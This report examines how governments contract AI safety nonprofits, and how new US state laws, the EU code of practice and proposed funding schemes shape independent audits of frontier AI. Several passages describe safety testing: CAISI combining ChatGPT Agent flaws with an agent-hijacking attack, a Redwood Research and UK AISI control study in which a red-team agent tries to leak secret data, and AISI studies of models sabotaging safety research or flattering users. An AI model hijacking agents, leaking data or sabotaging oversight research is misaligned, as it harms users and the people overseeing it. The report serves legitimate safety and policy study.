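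The European Commission's tender notice, *Artificial Intelligence Act*, sets out similar work for each of the five risks. The contractors first hold workshops with the AI Office to describe how the harm could happen and at what point a model would become too dangerous. They then build new tests and fit existing public ones into the same scheme. They also write a standard procedure and report template, brief officials regularly on new models and incidents, and carry out harder studies on request. One such study is an *uplift study*, which measures how much better people do a dangerous task with a model's help than without it.

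METR, Epoch AI and EquiStamp (an American company that stress-tests AI) won contracts in late 2025 for the work on loss of control, according to The Irish Times' *You should freak out* (2026). The budget for this work was €1.8 million, according to the LessWrong post *Your AI safety org could get EU funding*. METR hasn't published the value of its contract, but even the full €1.8 million would be small compared with the donations METR receives.

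FAR.AI leads the CBRN work, also budgeted at €1.8 million, for three years. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) names two partners, SecureBio and the French group SaferAI, which studies AI risk management. GovAI, EquiStamp and the consultancy Nemesys Insights are subcontractors. FAR.AI is also a subcontractor on the manipulation lot, and EquiStamp works on both CBRN and loss of control. The Commission is therefore relying on a small group of specialists who know one another's work, and a mistaken assumption they share could affect several of its tests.

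The Commission will keep the new tests private. This prevents developers from training their models on the answers, but it also prevents other researchers from finding errors like those in the chemistry and biology questions of Humanity's Last Exam. The AI Office could reduce the risk of undetected errors by having a group outside the winning consortia check the tests in confidence.

### Contracts and joint research with the UK AISI

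The British government buys more research from nonprofits than it receives from them for free. Procurement notices from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which housed the UK AISI until July 2026, list the value of several contracts.

| Supplier | Work | Value | How DSIT chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities UK | Research and evaluations on models' cyber and autonomous abilities | £5 million | From 18 bids |
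| Smarter Society | Running a fund to buy outside evaluations, October 2024 to March 2025 | £2.3 million | From an approved pool of suppliers |
| Mila | Delivering the second International AI Safety Report | £720,000 | Directly |
| SaferAI | Reviewing the institute's methods of risk assessment | £63,543 | Directly |

Rethink Priorities UK shares its name with the American think tank that houses IAPS. DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) shows that quality counted for 70 per cent of the decision, price for 20 and social value for 10. The contract's final value was £5 million, twice the first estimate.

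DSIT hired Smarter Society, a small company, because the UK AISI wanted to "massively increase" the number of tests it could run for dangerous abilities (DSIT, 2025). The contract was worth £2.3 million, which is a lot for five months of administration, so it probably included money for the people who built the tests.

Under a contract recorded in DSIT's *Justification* (2025), the department pays SaferAI, a nonprofit, to examine a government institute, which reverses the usual roles. This is a useful check on a body whose own tests influence ministers. But DSIT chose SaferAI without a competition, citing technical reasons, and the department being reviewed is paying the reviewer, as AI companies pay many of their assessors. In the United States, the House Science Committee had raised a similar concern about competition in its letter on the money expected to go to RAND.

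The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) also gives grants, which leave researchers freer than contracts to choose their questions. The UK government set aside £5 million for the institute's Challenge Fund, which offered £50,000 to £200,000 per project (AI Security Institute, *AISI Challenge Fund*). According to the institute, the Alignment Project gave larger grants, of up to £1 million, and its funders include Anthropic and OpenAI.

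METR lists the UK AISI as both a partner and a funder, without giving an amount. Each has also released software that helps the other. The UK AISI published Inspect, a free tool for running evaluations, in 2024, and METR later moved its tests to it. METR then released Hawk, its platform for running evaluations in the cloud on a very large scale. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) counts "at least one government unit" among Hawk's intended users.

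In January 2025, Redwood Research and the UK AISI published a paper on how a developer could argue that an AI agent would be unable to leak secret data. In their example, one team plays an agent trying to leak the data, another team tries to stop it, and the developer uses the result to estimate the risk in real use. The paper gave both organisations a published method that companies could adopt. Tomek Korbak, who co-wrote it while at the UK AISI, later joined OpenAI and lost his job there in the October dismissals.

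### The International AI Safety Report

Governments at the 2023 AI summit in Britain commissioned a shared summary of the scientific evidence on advanced AI, which became the International AI Safety Report, chaired by Yoshua Bengio. DSIT's *International Resource* (2025) records a contract of about ten months with Mila, the institute Bengio founded, to find and recruit the experts needed to deliver the second edition, published in February 2026.

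Nonprofits contribute writers as well as research to the International AI Safety Report. People from Epoch AI, GovAI and the Center for AI Safety helped write the first edition, published in January 2025, alongside university researchers. A panel of experts nominated by governments and international bodies advised the writers.

The report's second edition records a split among experts, with some considering human extinction plausible and others dismissing it. Some of its writers fear a catastrophe, but the report does not present their view as settled. More than 100 experts contributed, and over 30 countries and international organisations backed the project, so the writers had to produce a text that people with very different views could accept. This format suits a summary of evidence better than an urgent warning about one company's model.

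### Staff who move into government

In April 2024 the US Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, named Paul Christiano head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. Christiano had founded the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, and had helped to invent tests of frontier models. His new job was to design and run such tests for the government.

In March of that year, VentureBeat reported that some NIST staff were threatening to resign over Christiano's expected appointment, because they thought his links with effective altruism could compromise the agency's objectivity. Christiano gave up his seat on Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors.

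US ethics rules usually bar new officials for a year from matters involving a former employer. The rule covers contracts and disputes with that employer, but not general guidance such as NIST AI 800-1. Christiano could therefore have worked on the guidance while METR, his former colleagues' organisation, was commenting on it. There is no evidence that he gave METR's advice special treatment, and the other nonprofits could comment on the same draft. A public summary of how NIST handled each comment would have made any favouritism easier to detect.

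People also move from government to nonprofits. Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist of the UK AISI before he led Resolution, which received Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant. A nonprofit with that much money can offer higher salaries than a ministry, so philanthropy can weaken a public institute as well as supply it with staff. Fellowships such as Horizon's avoid this pay gap because a nonprofit pays the salary.

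### What public institutes and nonprofits can each do

A government institute can hire people with security clearance and consult the intelligence services. This matters most for biological and nuclear weapons, where a researcher without classified knowledge may not know which of a model's answers would help an attacker. Taxes can also fund the institute, so it doesn't have to raise money from donors every year or two.

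Companies have given these institutes unusually deep access. *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how the UK AISI tested OpenAI's protections against biological misuse from May to August 2025. OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of the safeguards, helpful-only versions of the models, its internal policy guidance and the private reasoning of the models that monitor users. It also switched off the system that would have banned their accounts. OpenAI met the testers about once a week, fixed weaknesses as they found them and let them try again. The testers submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports.

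That July, CAISI staff found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that uses websites on a customer's behalf. The flaws looked harmless at first because of OpenAI's other protections. CAISI then combined them with an attack that hijacks the AI agent itself, and the combination worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the customer on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

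OpenAI wrote this account and had reason to present the partnerships favourably, but the details are specific and reflect well mainly on the testers. Both arrangements were voluntary. Like METR, the British and American institutes could not force OpenAI to give them access, though refusing a government carries more political risk than refusing a charity.

A nonprofit can speak more freely than a government official. METR argued against relying on pre-release tests when both governments had built their institutes largely around such tests. An official would have found it hard to publish the same criticism of a minister's policy. MIRI can campaign for an international halt that the US president opposes. A nonprofit can also publish results that embarrass a government, unless it obtained them under a contract with that government.

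Public institutes also have diplomatic and commercial interests to consider. In 2025, Britain signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI on using AI in public services while its AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing both companies' models. Secrecy limits what the public learns from an institute's best-informed staff. AISI says its work is too sensitive for it to publish all its methods and research aims.

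### The weakened US centre

CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in October 2026. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) said the centre had a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK AISI's, and no permanent head. The government hired a director in April and dismissed him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been running the centre alongside his main job.

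The centre has also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems perform. In August, members of Congress began asking why. By then, even OpenAI had called for policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear the White House could alter or suppress findings that the technology industry dislikes. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. The officials spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre, so the evidence for the new arrangement is weaker than the evidence for the small budget and the missing reports.

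The UK AISI has also moved closer to the head of government. When Andy Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, he abolished DSIT and placed the institute in the new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. But the British government announced that change publicly, and a named minister answers to Parliament for the institute. It is much harder for legislators to hold anyone accountable for an informal instruction.

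The AI Security Institute studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years and had over 100 technical staff by 2025. In late April and early May 2026, it released studies of whether models would sabotage safety research, how the wording of a question affects how much models flatter users, and how well GPT-5.5 could carry out cyberattacks. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of the institute's simulated multi-step attacks.

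The decline of the US centre, CAISI, affects nonprofits directly. SecureBio (2026) describes a contract from CAISI to develop biological tests as its first major government award of that kind. Groups that depend on the centre for contracts or classified expertise have few alternatives in Washington. AI companies have invited private assessors to test their systems, and Logan Koepke of the civil rights group Upturn told Associated Press that this leaves the purpose of government testing unclear. METR and similar groups can do some of the centre's work, but they don't have access to intelligence on what America's adversaries are trying to do.

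### Independence from the government that pays

A nonprofit that earns money from a government has a reason to soften its criticism of that government's policies. A group that wants its contract renewed can guess which criticisms would be unwelcome, even if officials never threaten it. The risk is greatest when one public body supplies a large part of the group's income.

METR earns little of its income from its European contract, and its conflict-of-interest test is broad enough to cover money from governments as well as companies. FAR.AI's limit on consulting income applies only to developers, so a public customer could become much more important to it. Small groups would struggle to meet a similar limit on income from any single government, because public contracts are large compared with their budgets. They could at least publish the value of each contract and whether the customer can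 block publication.

The contracts mostly protect the customer. The Commission's standard terms for services require a contractor to prevent conflicts of interest and keep information confidential, and they normally give the EU ownership of the results. These terms help stop a contractor from favouring a company it also works for, but they don't protect a contractor that disagrees with the Commission.

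British grant rules prohibit recipients from spending the money on lobbying government or Parliament. In 2016 ministers proposed a wider ban, which charities and scientists feared would stop them from using grant-funded research to advise on policy, but withdrew it after protests. US rules also forbid charities to use federal grants for lobbying. None of these rules stops a nonprofit from using other money to criticise the government, which is a good reason to keep private donors even when public contracts could cover the costs.

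Working for several governments reduces dependence on any one, but it can create tensions. SecureBio has helped both CAISI, whose mission includes opposing burdensome foreign rules on American technology, and the AI Office, which enforces the best known of those rules. Both bodies need to know whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, so the same expertise can serve both. SecureBio would find it harder to advise each of them on whether the EU should restrict an American model.

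### Concordia AI in China

Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise (a business with a public purpose), works on AI safety and describes itself as independent of any government. In July 2025 it published a framework for managing the risks of frontier AI with the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute. The framework covers cyberattacks, biological threats, mass persuasion and loss of control. For each, developers would set "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for outcomes they must not allow, much as Western companies do in their safety policies.

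Concordia also publishes English reports on AI safety research and policy in China, and one of its staff helped write the first International AI Safety Report. Most Western nonprofits lack the contacts, and often the language, to do this work. The work gives foreign governments a better idea of which precautions Chinese developers might accept.

The Shanghai laboratory co-wrote the framework with Concordia and also trains its own models, so it is one of the developers the framework is meant to guide. Concordia is less free than METR to object publicly if the laboratory falls short, and much less free to attack government policy, because Chinese authorities control which organisations may register and what they may publish and campaign for. Concordia's reports are therefore better evidence of what Chinese institutions have agreed to say about AI risk than of how strictly they act on it.

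## Laws and standards for independent audits

American AI companies can still legally refuse outside assessments. Illinois is the first state to make independent audits compulsory, and its requirement will apply to the largest developers from 2028. California has passed two laws on who may carry out audits, but neither requires developers to have one. The European Union's code of practice and a White House accord call for outside evaluators or auditors, but companies joined both voluntarily.

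| Instrument | What it requires | Starts | Who may audit | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | A yearly audit of each large frontier developer | 1 January 2028 | A competent third party with no financial interest in the developer | The developer |
| California SB 813 | A state scheme for recognising auditors, which developers need not use | The state must set its rules by 1 January 2028 | Auditors that apply and meet the state's criteria | Usually the company, at market rates |
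| California AB 1405 | Registration of anyone who audits AI systems for compliance with state law | 1 January 2029 | Registered auditors | Usually the company; auditors pay a registration fee |
| EU code of practice | Outside evaluation of the riskiest models, with exceptions | 2025, with EU enforcement of the underlying law from August 2026 | Qualified independent evaluators | Left to the parties |
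| White House accord | An external auditor for each company that signed | September 2026 | The company's choice | The company |

### The Illinois mandate

SB 315 passed the Illinois Senate by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, including the risk from models they use only internally. The bill text from the Illinois General Assembly defines a catastrophe as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

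Every year the developer must hire an outside auditor to check whether it has met its obligations under the Act. The auditor also assesses the company's internal controls, the procedures meant to keep it compliant. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor must have technical expertise and follow generally accepted auditing standards. A company that first qualifies as a large developer after the law takes effect has 90 days before the audit requirement applies.

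Auditors in Illinois will have rights that METR has never had. The developer must give them everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The developer must also publish a summary and a redacted report within 30 days, according to Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments. It can't withhold the whole report, whereas OpenAI could have done so under its contracts with assessors.

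The penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to Carahsoft, and only the state's attorney general can enforce them. Such a fine would barely affect a company as valuable as Anthropic, though the company might care a good deal about a published report that it had broken the law.

A more serious weakness is that the auditor checks compliance and does not judge whether the company's models are safe. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the test as whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the Act. The Act lists subjects that the framework must cover, but the developer writes the framework itself, so a company that promises monthly tests and skips one could do worse in an audit than a company that promises only a yearly test. An auditor would also have had little ground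 for faulting Anthropic when it dropped its pledge to pause, because the new policy no longer contained the promise.

The developer also chooses and pays its auditor. It can't make the fee depend on the result, but Illinois has no official list of approved auditors and no public body that assigns them. The law therefore requires an audit but leaves the developer most of the control over who does it, and a developer that dislikes one year's report can hire a different auditor the next year.

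### California's two laws

SB 813 began as a much stronger bill. Under the earlier versions, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the attorney general would have approved private bodies for three years at a time to certify AI models as safe. If a certified model then injured someone, the court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses names Fathom, which promotes independent verification organisations, as the source of the bill.

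The legislature removed the presumption and the certificates from SB 813 before Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), California's Government Operations Agency can designate an auditor as an independent verification organisation if the auditor has shown expertise in assessing AI risks. Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, which announced the signing, calls the scheme voluntary, meaning that developers can choose not to take part.

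The agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria, an application process and a procedure for suspending organisations that fail to meet the criteria. The law sets no date by which the agency must designate anyone, although *California is deciding who may verify AI*, an article on McNerney's website, treats 1 January 2028 as the deadline for certifying organisations. Nonprofits, universities and companies can all apply. A designated organisation must report every year on its methods and on any funding change that affects its independence.

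A developer's main legal reason to hire one of these organisations is that an audit that met the state's standards is relevant evidence if someone sues over harm from an AI system, though it doesn't decide the case. Dropping the presumption probably reduced demand for audits. It also weakened companies' incentive to look for a lenient certifier, which would have been strong if a certificate protected them in court. Connecticut chose something in between in May 2026. Its pilot programme will approve up to five verification organisations, and companies that pass can use the result to support their defence in a civil case.

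#### The register of auditors

From 2029, AB 1405 requires anyone who sells or conducts a "covered" audit in California to register first. A covered audit examines the controls, processes or systems that an AI company needs to comply with state law. A nonprofit would probably have to register to check whether a developer is following the safety framework California requires, but probably not to test whether a model can help make a weapon.

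The conflict-of-interest rules in the text published by CalMatters are stricter than most that nonprofits have written for themselves. People working on an audit may not discuss a job with the company during the audit. Anyone who worked for the company in the previous 12 months and had real responsibility for the subject of the audit may not take part. Auditors also can't assess their own work, so Apollo Research, for example, could not audit a developer's monitoring if it had built the monitoring system.

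Under these rules, the METR evaluator who discussed a job with Anthropic while assessing the company would have had to withdraw from the assessment or end the discussions. But the legislature dropped a stricter rule from an earlier version of the bill, which would have barred auditors from taking a job with the company for a year after the audit. The final version lets them start negotiating the day after they finish, so an auditor who hopes for such a job has a reason to be lenient throughout the audit.

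Every report must describe the limits of the audit, including anything the auditor could not assess and any material gap in the evidence. This requirement is similar to the right Apollo negotiated with OpenAI in November 2026. However, the auditor has to give the report only to the company it audited, and AB 1405 does not require anyone to publish it.

The state treats licensed accountants who follow their profession's standards as having met the law's requirements on independence and on the contents of reports. This avoids duplicate rules, but accounting standards cover independence much better than they cover how to test an AI model. Nonprofits without a licence have to learn a new set of rules and document their compliance.

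The California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025) reports the agency's estimate that an earlier version of the proposed register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year. The higher figure is about what the federal government spends on its own testing centre.

### The European code and the White House accord

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. A code of practice that the European Commission published in July 2025 gives companies a recognised way to show that they comply. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to test a model themselves and to have qualified independent evaluators test it too. Meta refused to sign the code that summer, but it still has to satisfy the Act by other means.

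The code lets a company skip outside evaluation in two cases. The first is when the model is at least about as safe as one that has already gone through the process. The second is when the company looked early for a suitable evaluator and found none, for example after a public call lasting 20 business days. In the second case, the company must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. This exception is realistic, since few groups can do this work, but it means a shortage of evaluators excuses companies from outside evaluation in Europe.

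The White House accord is weaker. On 29 September 2026 the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed with President Trump to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called the accord morally binding, but no court can enforce it. Kalkar and colleagues argue that it endorses self-regulation and could reduce the value of independent verification. OpenAI nonetheless cited it when announcing its embedded assessors in November, so the accord may have influenced at least one company.

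### Bills in Congress

The FRONTIER AI Act, H.R. 9925, would go further than Illinois. Sponsors from both parties introduced it in July 2026. It would require very large frontier developers to be assessed every six months by assessors licensed through the Department of Commerce. In October, Kalkar and colleagues still listed the bill as introduced. If Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

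The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft from June, also proposes audits twice a year by organisations that the federal testing centre would license. It would protect those organisations from lawsuits unless they committed wilful misconduct. Without some protection, a small charity might not dare to audit a large company, because the cost of defending one lawsuit could close it. But the draft would also protect careless auditors. Arthur Andersen collapsed after the Enron scandal, and other accounting firms learned that a bad audit could destroy them. An AI auditor with this immunity would have less to fear from doing a bad audit.

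The draft would also override some state laws on AI. It could therefore replace developers' definite duty in Illinois with a federal system that depends on a centre with a small budget and no permanent head.

Anthropic has proposed its own bill to Congress. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the bill would let the government act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of a catastrophe that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. This threshold would rarely affect ordinary products. It would also require evaluators to show that a disaster was close, and METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol suggests that they often can't measure a dangerous ability precisely enough to do that.

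### How much an audit can establish

Two auditors can examine the same company and provide very different amounts of assurance. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) proposed a scale in *Frontier AI Auditing* to show this difference. Brundage runs the auditing institute AVERI, and his nearly 50 co-authors include people from METR, Apollo, Transluce, GovAI and the AI Underwriting Company. Many of their employers could gain work or influence if audits became normal. According to the paper, a listed author doesn't necessarily endorse every claim in it.

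An audit in this sense covers the whole company. Auditors would check the developer's claims about misuse, unintended behaviour of its systems, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. They would also compare its conduct with its own policies, the law and good industry practice. They would look at models the company uses only internally and at how its managers make safety decisions, because a test of one model can miss dangers that come from the people and computers around it.

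The scale has four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

- At AAL-1, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can speak mainly about a particular system. Brundage and colleagues consider this the best of current practice and want it as the minimum for all frontier AI.
- At AAL-2, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's word and assess its risks as a whole. The paper recommends this soon for the leading developers.
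- At AAL-3, auditors take still fewer assumptions on trust across the company's systems and procedures.
- At AAL-4, auditors can rule out the possibility that the company has deceived them about anything important.

If a developer claims that it monitors all its AI agents, an auditor at the lowest level might read the company's description and test the monitoring software. At the next level, the auditor could also study internal records and interview the engineers. At the highest level, the auditor would have to establish that the records were genuine and complete. Nobody can yet do this reliably, and Brundage and colleagues accept that AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not feasible with present methods.

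METR's first review of an Anthropic risk report, in 2025, belongs near the bottom of the scale because METR could not verify most of what Anthropic told it. The embedded assessments of 2026 move closer to AAL-2, though OpenAI's control over interviews and scope limits the assurance they provide. Illinois has not tied its audits to any such scale, so a careful compliance audit based mostly on company documents could satisfy the law and still offer little protection against a company that lied.

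Even with deeper access, an audit's findings may be out of date within weeks, because developers constantly change their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues want every audit to state the conditions under which it remains valid and to lapse automatically when one of them changes. A new model or a serious incident would trigger a fresh review. Illinois's yearly cycle is slow by comparison, since a leading developer may release several models between audits.

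To protect auditors' independence, the paper recommends compulsory disclosure of financial ties and standard contract terms, so that a company can't choose the auditor with the easiest conditions. People moving between a developer and an auditor, in either direction, would have to wait before starting the new job. The paper also calls for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

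### The minimum terms in AEF-1

While legislators were drafting these laws, evaluators wrote their own standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum conditions for calling an evaluation independent. Evaluators publish their report with a completed checklist of their ties, so readers can decide how much each tie matters.

Disclosure isn't always enough. According to Kalkar and colleagues, people should take no part in evaluating a company if they or their immediate family directly own shares in it. This rule would exclude Bak-Coleman's hypothetical founder, who gives his shares to his sister, but only if "immediate family" includes sisters and he disclosed the shares.

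California's AB 1405 is stricter than AEF-1 about employment. It looks back 12 months, while the AEF-1 checklist covers only employment during the evaluation. It also forbids job negotiations, which the checklist doesn't mention. But AEF-1 is in use now. It applies to tests of a model's dangerous abilities, and many of those tests probably fall outside AB 1405. Staff of Transluce, METR and AVERI helped write AEF-1, so the people bound by the standard also decide how demanding it is. They know the work well but have an obvious interest in rules they can meet.

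### Who should choose and pay the auditor

Companies in other industries have long hired their own auditors, sometimes with terrible results. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid rating agencies to judge how safe their securities were, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. The agencies gave top ratings to many securities backed by risky mortgages, and investors who trusted the ratings lost heavily when house prices fell. The trial in Gujarat found the same kind of leniency among pollution auditors.

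Kalkar and colleagues compare several other ways of paying for audits. Some of these researchers work at organisations that specialise in evaluation, so they too have an interest in a larger market for it.

| Arrangement | Risk of capture | Who bears the cost | Effect on capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company chooses and pays | High, because auditors want to keep the client | The company | Grows quickly if fees are good |
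| Regulator orders a review and the company pays | Lower if the regulator also picks the reviewer | The company, case by case | Work is irregular |
| Compulsory levy into a central pool | Low for each audit, but companies may lobby the pool's managers | All the companies covered | Steady income, with money for training |
| Trust funded by companies | Moderate, because the trust needs new money | Companies that volunteer | Depends on their goodwill |
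| Public grant or contract | Low from companies, higher from politicians | Taxpayers | Depends on the budget |
| Insurer requires and pays for the audit | Moderate, because insurers also compete for customers | The company, through its premiums | Grows only if developers buy insurance |

Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can already order a bank to pay for a review by an outside expert, and either the regulator or the bank appoints the expert. An AI regulator could use a similar power to order an inquiry after an incident like the attack on Hugging Face, without needing the company's invitation. But the regulator would need legal authority and enough knowledge to recognise when a review was necessary.

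Meta funds its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions to remove posts, through an irrevocable trust. It put in $130 million to cover six years and could not take the money back after an unwelcome ruling, but the board still needs Meta to top up the trust. A similar trust would protect AI auditors for a few years at a time, and they would have the most reason to please the companies as the money ran out.

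Public money avoids that problem, but a government can quickly lose interest, as the recent history of the US testing centre shows. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, takes money from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle makers, and committees independent of them judge the research. Neither funder can easily dictate a result that the other would dispute.

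Insurers have a reason to want accurate audits, because they pay when something goes wrong. In the 1890s, fire insurers helped to fund what became Underwriters Laboratories, which tested electrical goods. It later supported itself with fees from manufacturers, so even testing that insurers helped to fund can end up with companies paying for tests of their own products. Relying on insurers also works poorly for the worst outcomes, because their losses stop at the policy limit. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide first whether ordinary policies may exclude harm from AI.

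#### A compulsory pool

Kalkar and colleagues favour legislation that would make AI companies pay a levy into a fund in advance, with larger fees for companies whose systems take more work to audit. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees company auditors in the United States, already collects a similar compulsory fee from listed companies. Drug companies also pay the US Food and Drug Administration to review their products.

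A separate administrator would hold the money and choose the auditor. Candidates would submit a plan stating what they intended to test and what information they needed. A committee would reject unsuitable plans before comparing prices, and would divide the work among qualified groups. The company could object to an auditor if it had evidence of a conflict of interest or a lack of skill, but it could not pick a replacement. The administrator would pay auditors as they completed each stage, regardless of how many faults they found.

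If the company refused to hand over information, an arbitrator would settle the dispute. The auditor could also report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a company would gain nothing by hiding documents. Part of the fund would pay other groups to repeat some of the tests, and neither the companies nor the original auditor could stop them. These repeat tests are the best feature of the plan, because the Gujarat trial also relied on repeated measurements, and AI assessors almost never have their work checked this way.

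AI companies could easily afford the computing for regular assessments, but most charities would struggle to pay for it. The Hugging Face inquiry used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models. On that scale, two assessments a year for each of five developers would cost $4 million a year in computing.

Building the institutions would be harder. The plan requires a body to approve auditors, another to certify individual evaluators, researchers to validate the tests, an arbitrator and an administrator for the fund, and most of these do not exist. That is a lot to set up for a handful of frontier developers, though Kalkar and colleagues would extend the plan to businesses that use AI in settings such as schools and hiring. A levy doesn't end industry influence either. The Food and Drug Administration negotiates its fees with the drug companies every few years, and critics have long worried about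 its dependence on them.

Illinois could get much of the benefit sooner by still requiring developers to pay for audits but having a state official assign the auditor from a short list. Companies would then not choose their own auditors, although they would often get the same one again because few groups are qualified.

### Whether nonprofits should do the audits

A nonprofit has no shareholders who want repeat business from the companies it examines, and it can refuse their fees. It can also spend months on a question that no customer would pay to have answered. These are good reasons to trust METR's judgement of a risk report over that of a firm the developer hired.

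They are weaker reasons for having nonprofits do the yearly audits. Few nonprofits can do this work, and those that can are small. A yearly audit has a legal deadline, and most of the work is checking whether a company did what it promised. If METR audited even three developers every year, it would have fewer people to invent tests or investigate incidents. Its donors could also lose interest in routine compliance work, even though a developer would still need its audit.

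The audit fee is another difficulty for nonprofits that limit their funding from AI companies. METR accepts no money from them, so it could take an Illinois audit only if donors paid for it or it changed its rule. If donors paid, charitable money would cover a compliance cost for some of the richest companies in the world. FAR.AI allows some income from developers, but a charity with the same cap and $10 million a year could accept at most $1 million in fees.

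Accounting and consulting firms could grow much faster. They have thousands of staff, professional rules on independence and long experience of handling confidential information. They would bring in people from outside the small circle of friends and former colleagues that now does much of the testing. But they know less about frontier models, and many sell advice to the companies they might audit. After the Enron scandal, Congress banned accounting firms from selling certain other services to the listed companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues want a similar ban for AI auditors. Without one, a developer could reward a favourable report with a consulting contract.

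Specialist companies such as Irregular already have the technical skill. But they would depend on fees from very few customers, so losing one could be more dangerous for them than for a large accounting firm.

METR has never asked to be the industry's auditor, and Barnes would rather it designed methods and checked other people's tests. Brundage and colleagues, who include Chris Painter and two other METR staff, expect there to be both for-profit and nonprofit auditors. Their paper proposes a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation.

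METR's skills would suit that supervisory work better than the yearly audits. Firms could check compliance for a fee, while nonprofits repeated a sample of the firms' tests and published any disagreement. This would use the nonprofits' independence where it matters most and require far fewer of their staff. The nonprofits would also need access to the same evidence the firms had seen. SB 315 gives that access only to the auditor the developer hires, so in Illinois a nonprofit would still need the developer's permission to repeat the work.
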